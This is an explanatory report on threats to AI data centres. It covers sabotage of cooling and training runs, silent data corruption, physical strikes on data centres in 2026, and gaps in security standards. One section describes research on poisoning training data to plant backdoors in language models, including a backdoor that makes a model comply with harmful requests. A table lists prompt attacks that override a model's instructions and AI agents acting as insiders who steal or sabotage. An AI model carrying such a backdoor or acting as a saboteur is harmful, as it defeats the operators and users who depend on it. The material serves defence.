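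The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* reports that the attack affected 700 stores. One store manager in Normandy had his equipment running again the same day and threw away €3,000 worth of food, while two stores in Alsace lost €270,000 worth between them. Paris prosecutors said the attack had also caused fires, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). The group that owns Intermarché, one of the chains hit, had no reports of fires at its stores, according to Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food*.

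The Danish manufacturer Danfoss said most of the affected equipment was old models that no longer received security updates. A scan in August had still found 3,726 controllers of one Danfoss model on the public internet. Investigators had not confirmed which weakness the attackers used, according to Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack*. They also looked at equipment from two other brands, Copeland and Dixell, according to Volný's *Hackeři zaútočili na supermarkety. Místo krádeže peněz zničili potraviny za miliony* (2026). No group had publicly claimed responsibility. The damage looks like sabotage, but the motive is unknown.

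An AI data centre would probably notice such an attack much sooner, because it has staff on duty at night and its accelerators would start shutting down. It might also lose less, because accelerators that shut down in time will work again, whereas thawed food is worthless. But water from a sprinkler above the racks could do more harm than the heat. The number of stores hit in one night is more worrying for data centres, because an operator that uses the same cooling controller at every campus could lose its spare capacity at the same time.

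### Interrupting the computing service

A saboteur can also make the computing unreliable without damaging the building. A few extra failures might not stand out among the usual ones. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training its largest Llama 3 language model on 16,384 GPUs.

Newer runs are larger and fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's experience, puts the rate at one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. If the whole job has to restart each time, recovery takes up to ten minutes, which can leave only eight minutes, or 44% of the time, for training.

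On these figures, ordinary failures waste about 33 minutes of every hour. If a saboteur caused one more failure an hour, the loss would rise to 43 minutes and useful time would fall from 44% to 28%. The operator would see 104 failures a day instead of 80, and might mistake the increase for a bad batch of hardware.

Salpekar and colleagues built a system that restarts only the group of machines containing the fault while the others continue training. It cuts the stoppage to three minutes and raises useful time to 80%. An extra failure every hour would then cause a stoppage of about three minutes instead of ten, so designing systems to recover from ordinary faults also makes this kind of sabotage less effective.

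Meta found during the Llama 3 training run that one slow GPU could hold up thousands of others. Slow GPUs were hard to find because they still worked, so an operator could lose computing time without a crash to investigate.

### Silent data corruption

A fault can also damage the model while the run appears healthy. Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error, for example when a chip multiplies two numbers incorrectly and the training software accepts the answer. Error-correcting codes protect data in memory, but the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that they do not cover the circuits that do the arithmetic. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that one wrong value can spread to the whole model because accelerators combine their results.

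*Gemini* (2023) reports that Google expected silent data corruption to affect the training of its Gemini models every week or two. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it. In a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values.

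The damage is hard to predict. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on defective ones that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. Most of the errors were small, but they could still lead to a model with different weights, and some caused spikes in the loss, which measures how wrong a model's predictions are.

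In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately inserted errors into two small models. The errors with the largest immediate effect on the loss tended to fade as training continued. Errors in the calculations that determine how strongly the model connects one word to another barely affected the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end. An alarm that responds only to sudden spikes could therefore miss the most lasting damage. Each model had fewer than 140 million parameters, so frontier models may behave differently.

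Developers look for corruption by doing the same calculation more than once. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta repeats a training step and compares checksums, short numbers computed from the results. If the checksums differ, the system compares results across the GPUs in a server and removes the server if one GPU's result differs from the rest. This caught more than twice as much corruption as the manufacturer's tool. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) watch for suspicious changes to the model and recompute the latest step when they find one. This limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

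### Fault or sabotage?

These methods work against accidents because a random fault is unlikely to produce the same wrong answer twice. A saboteur who altered the firmware or the training code might produce the same wrong answer every time, on every machine, and the checks would then find nothing unusual. It is unknown how well the methods work against a deliberate attacker, because the experiments tested hardware faults.

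Comparing training runs on different kinds of hardware might help detect sabotage. Meta trained dozens of models on both AMD and Nvidia chips, and the final losses were within 0.3% of each other. A larger gap could reveal tampering with one manufacturer's firmware, but the comparison would miss tampering with training code that runs on both.

Operators can also make the opposite mistake and suspect sabotage when a fault is ordinary. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues) reports that engineers often cannot tell hardware faults from software problems, and that the usual stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. Suppose one in 1,000 unexplained data corruptions is deliberate, and firmware that does not match the manufacturer's copy is 100 times as common in sabotage as in ordinary faults. If investigators find such firmware, the chance of sabotage is still only about 9%,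 which is enough to justify an investigation but not to accuse anyone.

The type of failure can also suggest sabotage. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's run, so an unexplained cooling failure is more suspicious than a faulty GPU. Corruption that stays with one server when the job moves elsewhere is likely due to a defect, but if it follows an account or a software version, the operator has reason to check who changed what.

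The need to resume training makes such an investigation harder. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, removes whole groups of suspect machines without waiting to find the exact cause, according to Wan and colleagues. That makes sense when thousands of accelerators are idle, but repairing or reinstalling the machines can destroy the evidence. An operator could copy the firmware and logs first, or set one machine aside untouched.

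Wan and colleagues also sort the causes of failures in ByteDance's largest jobs into infrastructure and user code, with no category for deliberate acts. Yet in October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model, though it said reports of the damage were greatly exaggerated. Defences against outside hackers would not have been enough to stop an insider.

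### Ten days of wasted training

Suppose someone corrupts a training run on 100,000 B200s on day 20, and the developer notices on day 30. Every checkpoint saved in between contains the damage. The developer has to return to the checkpoint from day 20 and repeat ten days of computing, worth about $228 million at the rental price used earlier. If it has deleted all checkpoints more than a week old, it has to start again, which costs the $685 million calculated earlier.

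Isolated backups do not solve this problem, because they also save any damage to the model. The developer needs old copies too, which are relatively cheap to store. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. According to Wan and colleagues, a common training method keeps extra data six times the size of the weights, so a full checkpoint takes up about 14 terabytes. Thirty daily copies would need 420 terabytes, or about $8,400 a month if storage costs $20 per terabyte.

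The developer still has to find the last clean copy. If it has a test that detects the damage, it can start with the middle checkpoint and halve the remaining range each time, so thirty copies need at most five tests. Without such a test, it has to decide whether to discard ten days of work on suspicion. Xia and colleagues found that some errors fade by themselves. If the chance of lasting damage is 20%, going back makes financial sense only if a damaged model would cost the developer more than $1.14 billion. Spending a few days on better tests may be cheaper.

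### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also corrupt a model without causing calculation errors, by adding harmful examples to its training data. This is called data poisoning, and it can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, as researchers had often assumed. This would make large models harder to poison, because they train on more data. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more data. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successful attack would make the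 model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

A hundred poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers trained existing models further. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. The backdoor in those tests made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

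The study shows that a small number of documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, but not that 250 web pages could compromise a leading commercial model. Frontier models can be far larger than 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is a simpler behaviour than writing insecure code for one particular customer. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

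Whether poisoning counts as an attack on the data centre depends on where it happens. Someone who puts harmful pages on a public website for a developer to collect never enters the facility, so guards and secure logins would not help. The developer has to filter its data and test the finished model. Altering files in the storage zone, or on the machines that bring data in, is an attack on the facility. Recording a digital fingerprint of every file on arrival would reveal later changes, provided the intruder could not also rewrite the fingerprints, but it would not detect poison already in the file.

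An attack by a contractor who writes poisoned examples for the developer falls between these cases. It comes through a supplier and can succeed without any breach at the data centre.

### When data centres drop off the grid

Sabotage of a data centre could also affect the electricity grid that supplies it. Two accidents in Virginia give an idea of the possible scale.

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester on a high-voltage line failed. The line's automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect it, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Data centres with about 1,500 megawatts of demand switched to backup power. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that the data centres' own protection systems had disconnected them. Many of these systems counted the dips and disconnected the data centre after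 three within a minute. Staff then had to reconnect the data centres by hand, so about 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours.

About 60 data centres dropped off the grid, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*. The sudden loss of demand left too much electricity on the grid, so voltage and frequency rose. The frequency settled in about four minutes, and operators brought the voltage back down.

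A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure on another line in northern Virginia. About 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power, and the grid operator PJM needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within its limits. In *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation for PJM, Wharton (2026) calls this the largest such transfer PJM has experienced and says the likely cause was the data centres' response to the voltage dip.

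Neither event was an attack, and neither caused a blackout. But a saboteur who could change the protection settings at many sites, or command them to switch to backup power together, might produce a similar loss of demand. In 2024, the saboteur would have had to reach dozens of data centres. Colossus 2 alone now has 1,246 megawatts of IT power, so if it drew all of that from the grid, it could cause a loss of demand almost as large as the one in 2024.

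Training can also make power demand swing without any change to the power equipment. During the Llama 3 run, power use could jump or fall by tens of megawatts when all the GPUs paused to save a checkpoint or when the job started or stopped. An intruder who controlled the scheduling of a much larger job might cause bigger swings and repeat them. On-site batteries and limits on how quickly a job can start or stop would reduce the effect of swings on the grid, whether deliberate or routine.

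## Physical attacks on data centres

Between March and October 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine hit at least 14 data centres with drones and missiles, counting one in Bahrain damaged by a near miss and one in Russia that was still under construction. Most were ordinary cloud or telecoms sites, but two also housed the supercomputers that the Russian technology company Yandex used to train its AI models.

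### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

On 1 March, soon after the start of the Iran war, objects struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. The site belongs to Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to 404 Media, firefighters cut off both the grid supply and the generators, which left the site without backup power.

AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf were disrupted for more than 24 hours.

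AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of one or more data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. In Bahrain, this worked for about a month after the first zone failed, but a second failed in April and the whole region went offline. AWS had been advising customers to move to other regions since the first failure, and most had moved by the second, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

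On 15 September, AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) adds that the company was still replacing equipment in the UAE and would not give its next update on Bahrain until early 2027. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but Altawell's *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified this.

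### Threats against Stargate UAE

On 3 April, an Iranian general published a video with satellite images of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. He threatened to strike it if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. The Revolutionary Guards had recently named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets", including Nvidia, Oracle and the Emirati company G42, which leads the project, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). The strike did not occur, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

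The threat of Iranian attacks appears to have changed plans for a 5-gigawatt, 26-square-kilometre campus in the UAE. Stargate UAE is the campus's first gigawatt. In September, people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the remaining capacity would probably be spread across the country. Officials were also considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and air defences, according to the Reuters report, carried by the Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how the changes might affect costs or dates.

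In mid-October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported in March that some investors still expected the Gulf to keep building. They also expected businesses to store data in more places, to Europe's benefit, while the UAE remained active in AI.

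### Russian and Ukrainian strikes

Russia began attacking Ukrainian data centres and mobile networks in September. It hit at least six data centres, and an attack on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 homes in the Kyiv region, according to Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026). Ukraine then struck five Russian sites in eleven days. The dates below come from Cotidianul's *Yandex, „Google-ul Rusiei”, lovită de trei ori în patru zile*, a Romanian summary of Associated Press reporting.

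| Date in October 2026 | Owner and place | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire and complete shutdown at the site of two of its three supercomputers |
| 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Partial shutdown |
| 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Out of service; the third supercomputer was here |
| 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Hit while under construction; the bank's services kept running |
| 18 | VKontakte's data centre, St Petersburg | Few details published |

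The Kaluga site was Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts, according to the Ukrainian drone maker quoted in Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). That is about a twentieth of the IT power at Colossus 2. Sberbank's project was worth about $360 million and due to be finished in 2027. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026) says it was unclear whether the attack would delay the project.

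The exchange continued after October, though the later reports rest on Russian claims. Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine* says Russia's defence ministry claimed in November that its drones had hit server rooms at a data centre called MKM Telecom, but did not disclose its location. In early December, the ministry claimed a strike on a regional data centre in Dnipro.

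### Restoring a service and replacing the chips

Yandex restored most of its essential cloud services within days by moving them to other data centres in Russia. According to Mediasat, rebuilding the damaged sites and installing new equipment could take up to six months if there are no further attacks. Experts quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) expected repairs to take months, possibly years.

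A map service can run on almost any spare server, but training a large model needs accelerators. Yandex's supercomputers used Nvidia A100s, which Russia cannot easily replace because of American export controls. The Vladimir machine could do 20.64 quadrillion calculations a second. An A100 can do at most 19.5 trillion a second of the kind used in supercomputer rankings, so the machine probably had only about a thousand of them. Yandex has not published a full account of the damage, but observers think the fires probably reached the chips.

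A company that can buy accelerators freely may still have to wait for them. If 100,000 B200s were out of use for six months, the lost computing time would be worth about $4.1 billion at the rental price used earlier, excluding the cost of new hardware. Backups would not reduce that loss, because the developer would still need accelerators to run its model. It could rent them elsewhere if enough were available.

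### What made the sites fragile

Data centres are large and stay in the same place for decades, so an attacker can study one for months. Satellite images may reveal a site even if its owner has not announced its location. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war, so strikes meant for the base could also damage the campus.

A large site helps the defender because a single strike may miss much of it. The strike on Kaluga disabled only some of the modules. But damage can spread from one system to the next. In the UAE, fire led to a power cut and firefighting led to water damage, both of which could affect servers that the drone had missed.

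Ginger Matchett of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told Egypt Independent (2026) that data centre protection had largely focused on cyberattacks. Fire could still destroy a facility that met every digital requirement of RAND's SL5.

### The Daejeon fire

A data centre can suffer heavy losses without being attacked. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were moving the backup power system at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea. The government shut down 647 systems, including postal, identity and tax services. The fire directly destroyed 96 of them.

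Many services returned within weeks, but the fire also destroyed G-Drive, an online storage system where civil servants kept their working documents. It held 858 terabytes and had no outside backup. Officials said it was too large to back up like the other systems.

That explanation is not very convincing. Copying 858 terabytes takes about eight days at 10 gigabits a second, and storing the copy would cost about $17,000 a month at the earlier price of $20 per terabyte. A secure government system would cost more, but probably still far less than recreating years of documents.

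The backup also has to be somewhere the same fire or drone cannot reach. Alexander Savitsky, who runs a Russian dating app with 8,000 users, had backed up its database to Yandex's cloud. After the strike on Sasovo, he could access neither the app nor the backup and did not know whether the data still existed, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026).

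### What each defence buys

Keeping copies in another region is the cheapest way to protect data. Model weights take only minutes to send over a fast connection, so developers can easily keep a backup in case of fire. But spies could steal any copy, so the second site needs protection as strong as the first. The law must also allow data to be stored there. Ukraine keeps government data abroad, including more than 15 petabytes with AWS, whereas Russian rules require companies to store data in Russia.

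Spare capacity keeps services running only up to the number of failures the owner has planned for. Suppose a company has five equal data centres, each 60% busy. If it loses one, the other four can take over its work by running at 75% of capacity. If it loses two, the remaining three are full. After a third loss, the company has to drop a third of its work. Yandex had practised for the loss of one data centre. It lost three in four days and then sharply limited the features of its services.

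Spreading computing across several sites makes it harder to destroy everything at once, but it requires more substations, fences and guards. It works better for inference, where each site can answer users independently, than for a training run that spans several sites. Power demand may still be a reason to disperse. The full UAE campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

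Hardening a data centre protects its accelerators, which are the hardest part to replace. New hardware makes this more practical because it needs less space. Al Bayan's *«سينتكس» تخطط لمجمع ذكاء اصطناعي بسعة 200 ميجاواط في العين* reports that a developer planning a campus at Al Ain airport in the UAE expects to fit 160 megawatts of computing into about 270 racks, compared with about 4,000 racks of 2022 equipment. The halls would be underground, with two independent grid connections. But they would still have to release heat, and at least some of the cooling and power equipment will probably be on the surface, where an attacker could damage it and stop the computing. The chips would survive and could restart once the surface equipment worked again.

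Air defence can protect the surface equipment too, but it has to be very reliable. If it has a 90% chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all the drones in a group of twenty is 12%. At 99% per drone, that chance rises to 82%. Private operators also depend on the government for interceptors, which it may need for cities or air bases. An analyst quoted by Hürriyet Daily News said Russia did not have enough air defence for such a large country.

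Operators can still build data centres in a war zone. An analyst told The National (2026) that Ukraine had doubled its data centre capacity while under attack. For most owners, it makes sense to buy backup copies in another region first. Concrete and interceptors make more sense where the accelerators are scarce or a government relies on them.

### Arson and bomb plots outside war zones

Data centres also face threats from individuals. In 2021, the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who wanted to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia, after an undercover agent gave him what he thought were explosives. He hoped to destroy about 70% of the internet, which was wildly unrealistic. A federal court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

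On Christmas Day 2020, a man set off a bomb in his camper van outside a telecoms building in Nashville, damaging it. The building lost its backup power within hours, and phone and internet services failed in several states. The FBI did not conclude that he was trying to disrupt communications.

A data centre's power supply is often easier to reach than the building. In September 2025, arsonists set fire to two electricity pylons in Berlin and cut off about 50,000 customers. An anonymous letter claiming responsibility named a nearby technology park as the target. Hills's *When the Cloud Becomes a Physical Target* cites research that counted thousands of physical security incidents on North American grids in recent years, from theft and vandalism to coordinated attacks on substations.

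Hills also passes on a warning from the Soufan Center, a security research group, that people are increasingly discussing and planning data centre sabotage online. This is evidence of hostility that an operator may want to tell its guards about. It should be counted separately from fires and explosions, because most people who post threats never act on them and someone preparing an attack may post nothing.

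### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of war protects civilian objects, and a data centre is normally one of them. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, it becomes a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. Destroying or disabling it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Russia, Ukraine, the UAE and Bahrain are parties to the protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, but lawyers widely regard this definition as binding on all states.

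The test applies to each site, so putting Nvidia or Oracle on a list does not make all of their buildings lawful targets. The American military uses AWS to run a version of Anthropic's model Claude, but that alone does not show that the sites in Bahrain and the UAE contributed to military action. Russia's defence ministry said the Dnipro data centre gave Ukrainian forces communications for processing intelligence and satellite images, according to L'Antidiplomatico's *Attacchi russi colpiscono un centro dati ucraino, snodi logistici e una locomotiva*. If that was true, the site probably met the first condition.

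Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelensky justified the Yandex strikes by saying that his country always responds "in mirror-like fashion". Retaliation is not a sufficient legal justification, because the protocol also forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would have to show that Yandex's sites contributed to Russian military action. The United States defines military targets more broadly than many other countries do, and includes some economic assets that sustain a war effort. Under that definition, it would be easier to justify attacking a cloud company that much of a country's economy depends on.

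A data centre that serves both an army and a hospital can be a military objective, but attacking it is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how far the hospital's loss of computing counts as civilian harm in itself, apart from the deaths and damage that follow from it. An unfinished data centre can also be a military objective, because the legal definition includes an object's "purpose", meaning its intended future use. The attacker would need good evidence of planned military use, since almost any data centre could serve an army one day.

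### Who pays for war damage

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes damage from war. Cover for lost income often applies only if the policy insures the physical damage that caused the loss, so the owner of a data centre damaged in a war may also be unable to claim for income lost while it is shut. Specialised insurers sell cover for war and political violence, but they can raise the price or withdraw the cover when the danger grows. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that such insurance has become more expensive in the Gulf.

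A drone attack by a state's armed forces clearly falls under a war exclusion. If a foreign intelligence service secretly pays an arsonist, the exclusion is harder to apply, because the insurer may have to prove who was behind the attack. Terrorism insurance might apply instead, depending on the policy and on how the government classifies the event.

After the NotPetya cyberattack, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck because they considered the attack an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023, finding that the exclusion in Merck's property policies required military action. In 2022, the London insurance market Lloyd's had told its insurers to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies. An operator may therefore have neither property nor cyber insurance that covers an attack by a state, whether by drone or through the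 cooling controls.

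## What the technical security standards cover and miss

Customers and insurers cannot inspect every lock and login at a data centre, so they usually ask the operator for a certificate or an auditor's report. An assessor issues either one if the operator meets a security standard well enough. The standard lists controls, which are the measures an organisation should have in place. The best-known standards are older than today's training clusters, and some of their assumptions do not hold for those clusters.

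### Controls with blanks

Many controls contain blanks that each organisation fills in. Control AC-3(2) in NIST's general catalogue requires two people to approve certain actions, but the organisation decides which ones. An operator might choose only the creation of administrator accounts. The assessor would then read the policy, interview staff and watch someone try to create an account alone. The operator would pass if the system refused, even if a single administrator could still delete every checkpoint.

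An overlay can close this loophole by narrowing the choice. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues tell operators to apply AC-3(2) above all to actions involving the most capable models or the keys that protect them.

An organisation can also choose which of its sites and systems are assessed. A certificate for a head office and a customer website does not cover the cooling controls at a campus in another state, so customers need to check the certificate's scope as well as the name of the standard.

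### ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and SP 800-53

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation that follows it must assess its risks, choose controls to reduce them, and justify leaving out any control on the standard's list. An accredited body can certify that the organisation does this properly, but the certificate does not guarantee that the controls would stop a particular attacker.

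An accountancy firm writes a SOC 2 report using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the audited company chooses whether to add availability, correct data processing, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. A customer worried about ransomware should check that the report covers availability.

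SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of more than a thousand controls. NIST publishes three shorter selections from it, called baselines, for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high harm. NIST issues no certificates. For an American government system, an official reads the assessor's findings and decides whether the system may operate.

ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and SP 800-53 do not specify which attackers an organisation must be able to stop. The protection required depends on the organisation's own risk assessment under ISO/IEC 27001, on what it has promised its customers under SOC 2, and mainly on the harm a breach would do under SP 800-53. RAND's security levels are defined by the attackers to be stopped, so an operator could pass all three assessments without knowing whether it meets SL2 or SL4.

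### Where the assumptions fail

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most widely used standards, including these three, with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. It concludes that none was designed for that purpose and identifies six main gaps. The list is not complete for the whole industry, because the paper covers only sites with one owner and one tenant, and shared facilities add conflicts between operator, tenant and model owner.

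Ordinary network security relies on dangerous traffic crossing a boundary, where a firewall can inspect it. In a training cluster, most traffic passes between accelerators and never leaves the cluster. If 100,000 accelerators each have a 400-gigabit-per-second connection, they can send up to 40,000 terabits a second. Inspecting all of that would take 40,000 firewalls that each handle one terabit a second, and any delay they added would slow the training. According to Guo and Tomlinson, these networks also use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read another's memory without involving the operating system, where security software normally runs.

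Operators also divide networks into segments so that an intruder in one segment has to break into the next. But the management plane reaches every segment, so an intruder who controls the BMCs or the firmware updates can spread across the whole cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation wants operators to treat the management plane as "Tier-0", a class that administrators usually reserve for systems that control everyone's access.

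Purchasing controls depend on a buyer being able to reject a supplier that refuses to answer questions. Only a few companies make AI accelerators and the specialised network parts that go with them, so an operator may have no alternative supplier. The operator must also trust more firmware than it would in an ordinary data centre, because accelerators, network cards and switches all run their own.

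The gap for checkpoints is narrower. Standards treat backups mainly as a means of recovery, while a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. But NIST's moderate baseline already requires organisations to encrypt backups (control CP-9(8)). It lets each organisation choose which backups this covers, so an operator that lists only its business records could leave checkpoints unencrypted. The foundation's proposal to define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data would fix this without a new control.

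Plans for detecting and containing an attack depend on being able to record suspicious traffic and disconnect suspicious machines. But a cluster's network may be too fast to record all its traffic, and disconnecting one server can halt a training run. If 100,000 B200s sit idle for six hours while staff rule out a false alarm, the lost time costs about $5.7 million at the rental price used earlier. After a few false alarms, staff may wait for better evidence, which gives a thief more time. The standards also lack common names for events such as weight theft or checkpoint tampering, so two operators might record the same kind of attack differently.

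The sixth gap concerns emanations, the electromagnetic and other signals that side-channel attacks exploit. Most data centre standards are written as if nobody nearby is measuring these signals, and they seldom recommend protection outside classified sites. That is reasonable for a company worried about criminals, but less so for one whose model weights a foreign intelligence service might want.

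### NIST's route from supercomputers to AI

NIST began with supercomputers. SP 800-223, published in 2024, divided them into the four zones and analysed the threats to each. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) turned that analysis into controls in a draft, SP 800-234, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*. They took the 287 controls of the moderate baseline, added one that limits how many sessions a user can have open at once, and adapted 60 controls to supercomputers, in some cases for a single zone. They wanted operators to be able to apply the controls without slowing their machines.

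Most of the controls that Guo and colleagues adapted concern computing. They adapted 14 on access, only two on physical protection (emergency power and water damage), and none on personnel or incident response. Their list also omits approval by two people and NIST's control against electromagnetic emanations.

A moderate baseline may suit a university supercomputer, but it is low for a site that must resist intelligence services. The Foundation for American Innovation advises AI operators to start from the high baseline. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full SL5 overlay on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which covers secret information. The choice of baseline could affect a future AI standard's strength as much as any control written specifically for AI.

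The US government's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and in July 2026 NIST published the draft of SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson. It analyses threats and suggests remedies, but it has no list of controls, so an assessor could not certify anyone against it. AI data centres are now roughly where supercomputers were in 2024, when they had a threat analysis but not yet an overlay of controls.

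### Threats and remedies in SP 800-239

The draft describes 14 groups of threats and challenges, and then six kinds of remedy. The table matches the main ones.

| Threat | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Requests written to use up computing time | Enough capacity in the access zone, logs of requests |
| Attacks through prompts | Distillation, or hidden instructions that override the model's own | Software that checks prompts before the model answers |
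| Escape from a virtual machine | One tenant reaches another's memory | Zero trust, confidential computing |
| Tampered software, data or models | The malicious component "torchtriton", aimed at users of the AI software PyTorch in 2022 | Zero trust, checks built in from the start |
| Malicious boot firmware | An implant that survives a new hard drive | Hardware root of trust |
| Insiders, including AI agents | Theft or sabotage by someone with a valid login | Monitoring, human approval of critical actions |
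| Faulty hardware | Crashes and silent data corruption | Spare hardware, checkpoints, repeating only the lost part of a step |
| Links between sites | Interception of training traffic | Nothing specific |

Zero trust means checking every user, device and program at each request, even inside the network. A hardware root of trust is a component that nobody can alter and that verifies other software before it runs. Guo and Tomlinson believe that operators can combine these measures with high performance, but they give no figures for the slowdown. Zero trust works well for logins and stored files, but checking each exchange between accelerators would run into the same problem of volume as the firewalls.

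Another remedy is to log users' questions and the model's answers, which lets operators spot distillation. In the hospital example, though, those logs would contain information about patients, and a spy might find them easier to steal than the weights. Operators would need to encrypt the logs and delete them early, but early deletion makes slow attacks harder to investigate.

The draft offers little or no specific remedy for some of the threats it describes, though Guo and Tomlinson present its remedies as a foundation, not a complete list. They warn that an accelerator's memory may still hold one tenant's data when the next tenant arrives, but their remedies do not include clearing it. They also describe several weaknesses in BMCs, but their remedies do not mention BMCs. The Foundation for American Innovation, by contrast, recommends isolating management networks and restricting access to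 BMCs. Guo and Tomlinson also write that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use by attackers has fallen by "more than 1,000" since 2018, but they do not give a unit.

### Outside the scope of the draft

Private companies do not have to follow SP 800-239, but a final version may be included in government purchasing rules and commercial contracts, as SP 800-53 was, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley Rein. The firm also notes that the draft describes security as a shared responsibility but gives operators more of the work than tenants or model owners.

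The draft is voluntary, but a more serious limit is that it excludes the site perimeter, buildings, OT, supply chain and personnel, which NIST has left to a later initiative. An operator could follow every recommendation in the draft and still leave its cooling controllers on the public internet, as French supermarkets did. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres currently lack established security standards of their own.

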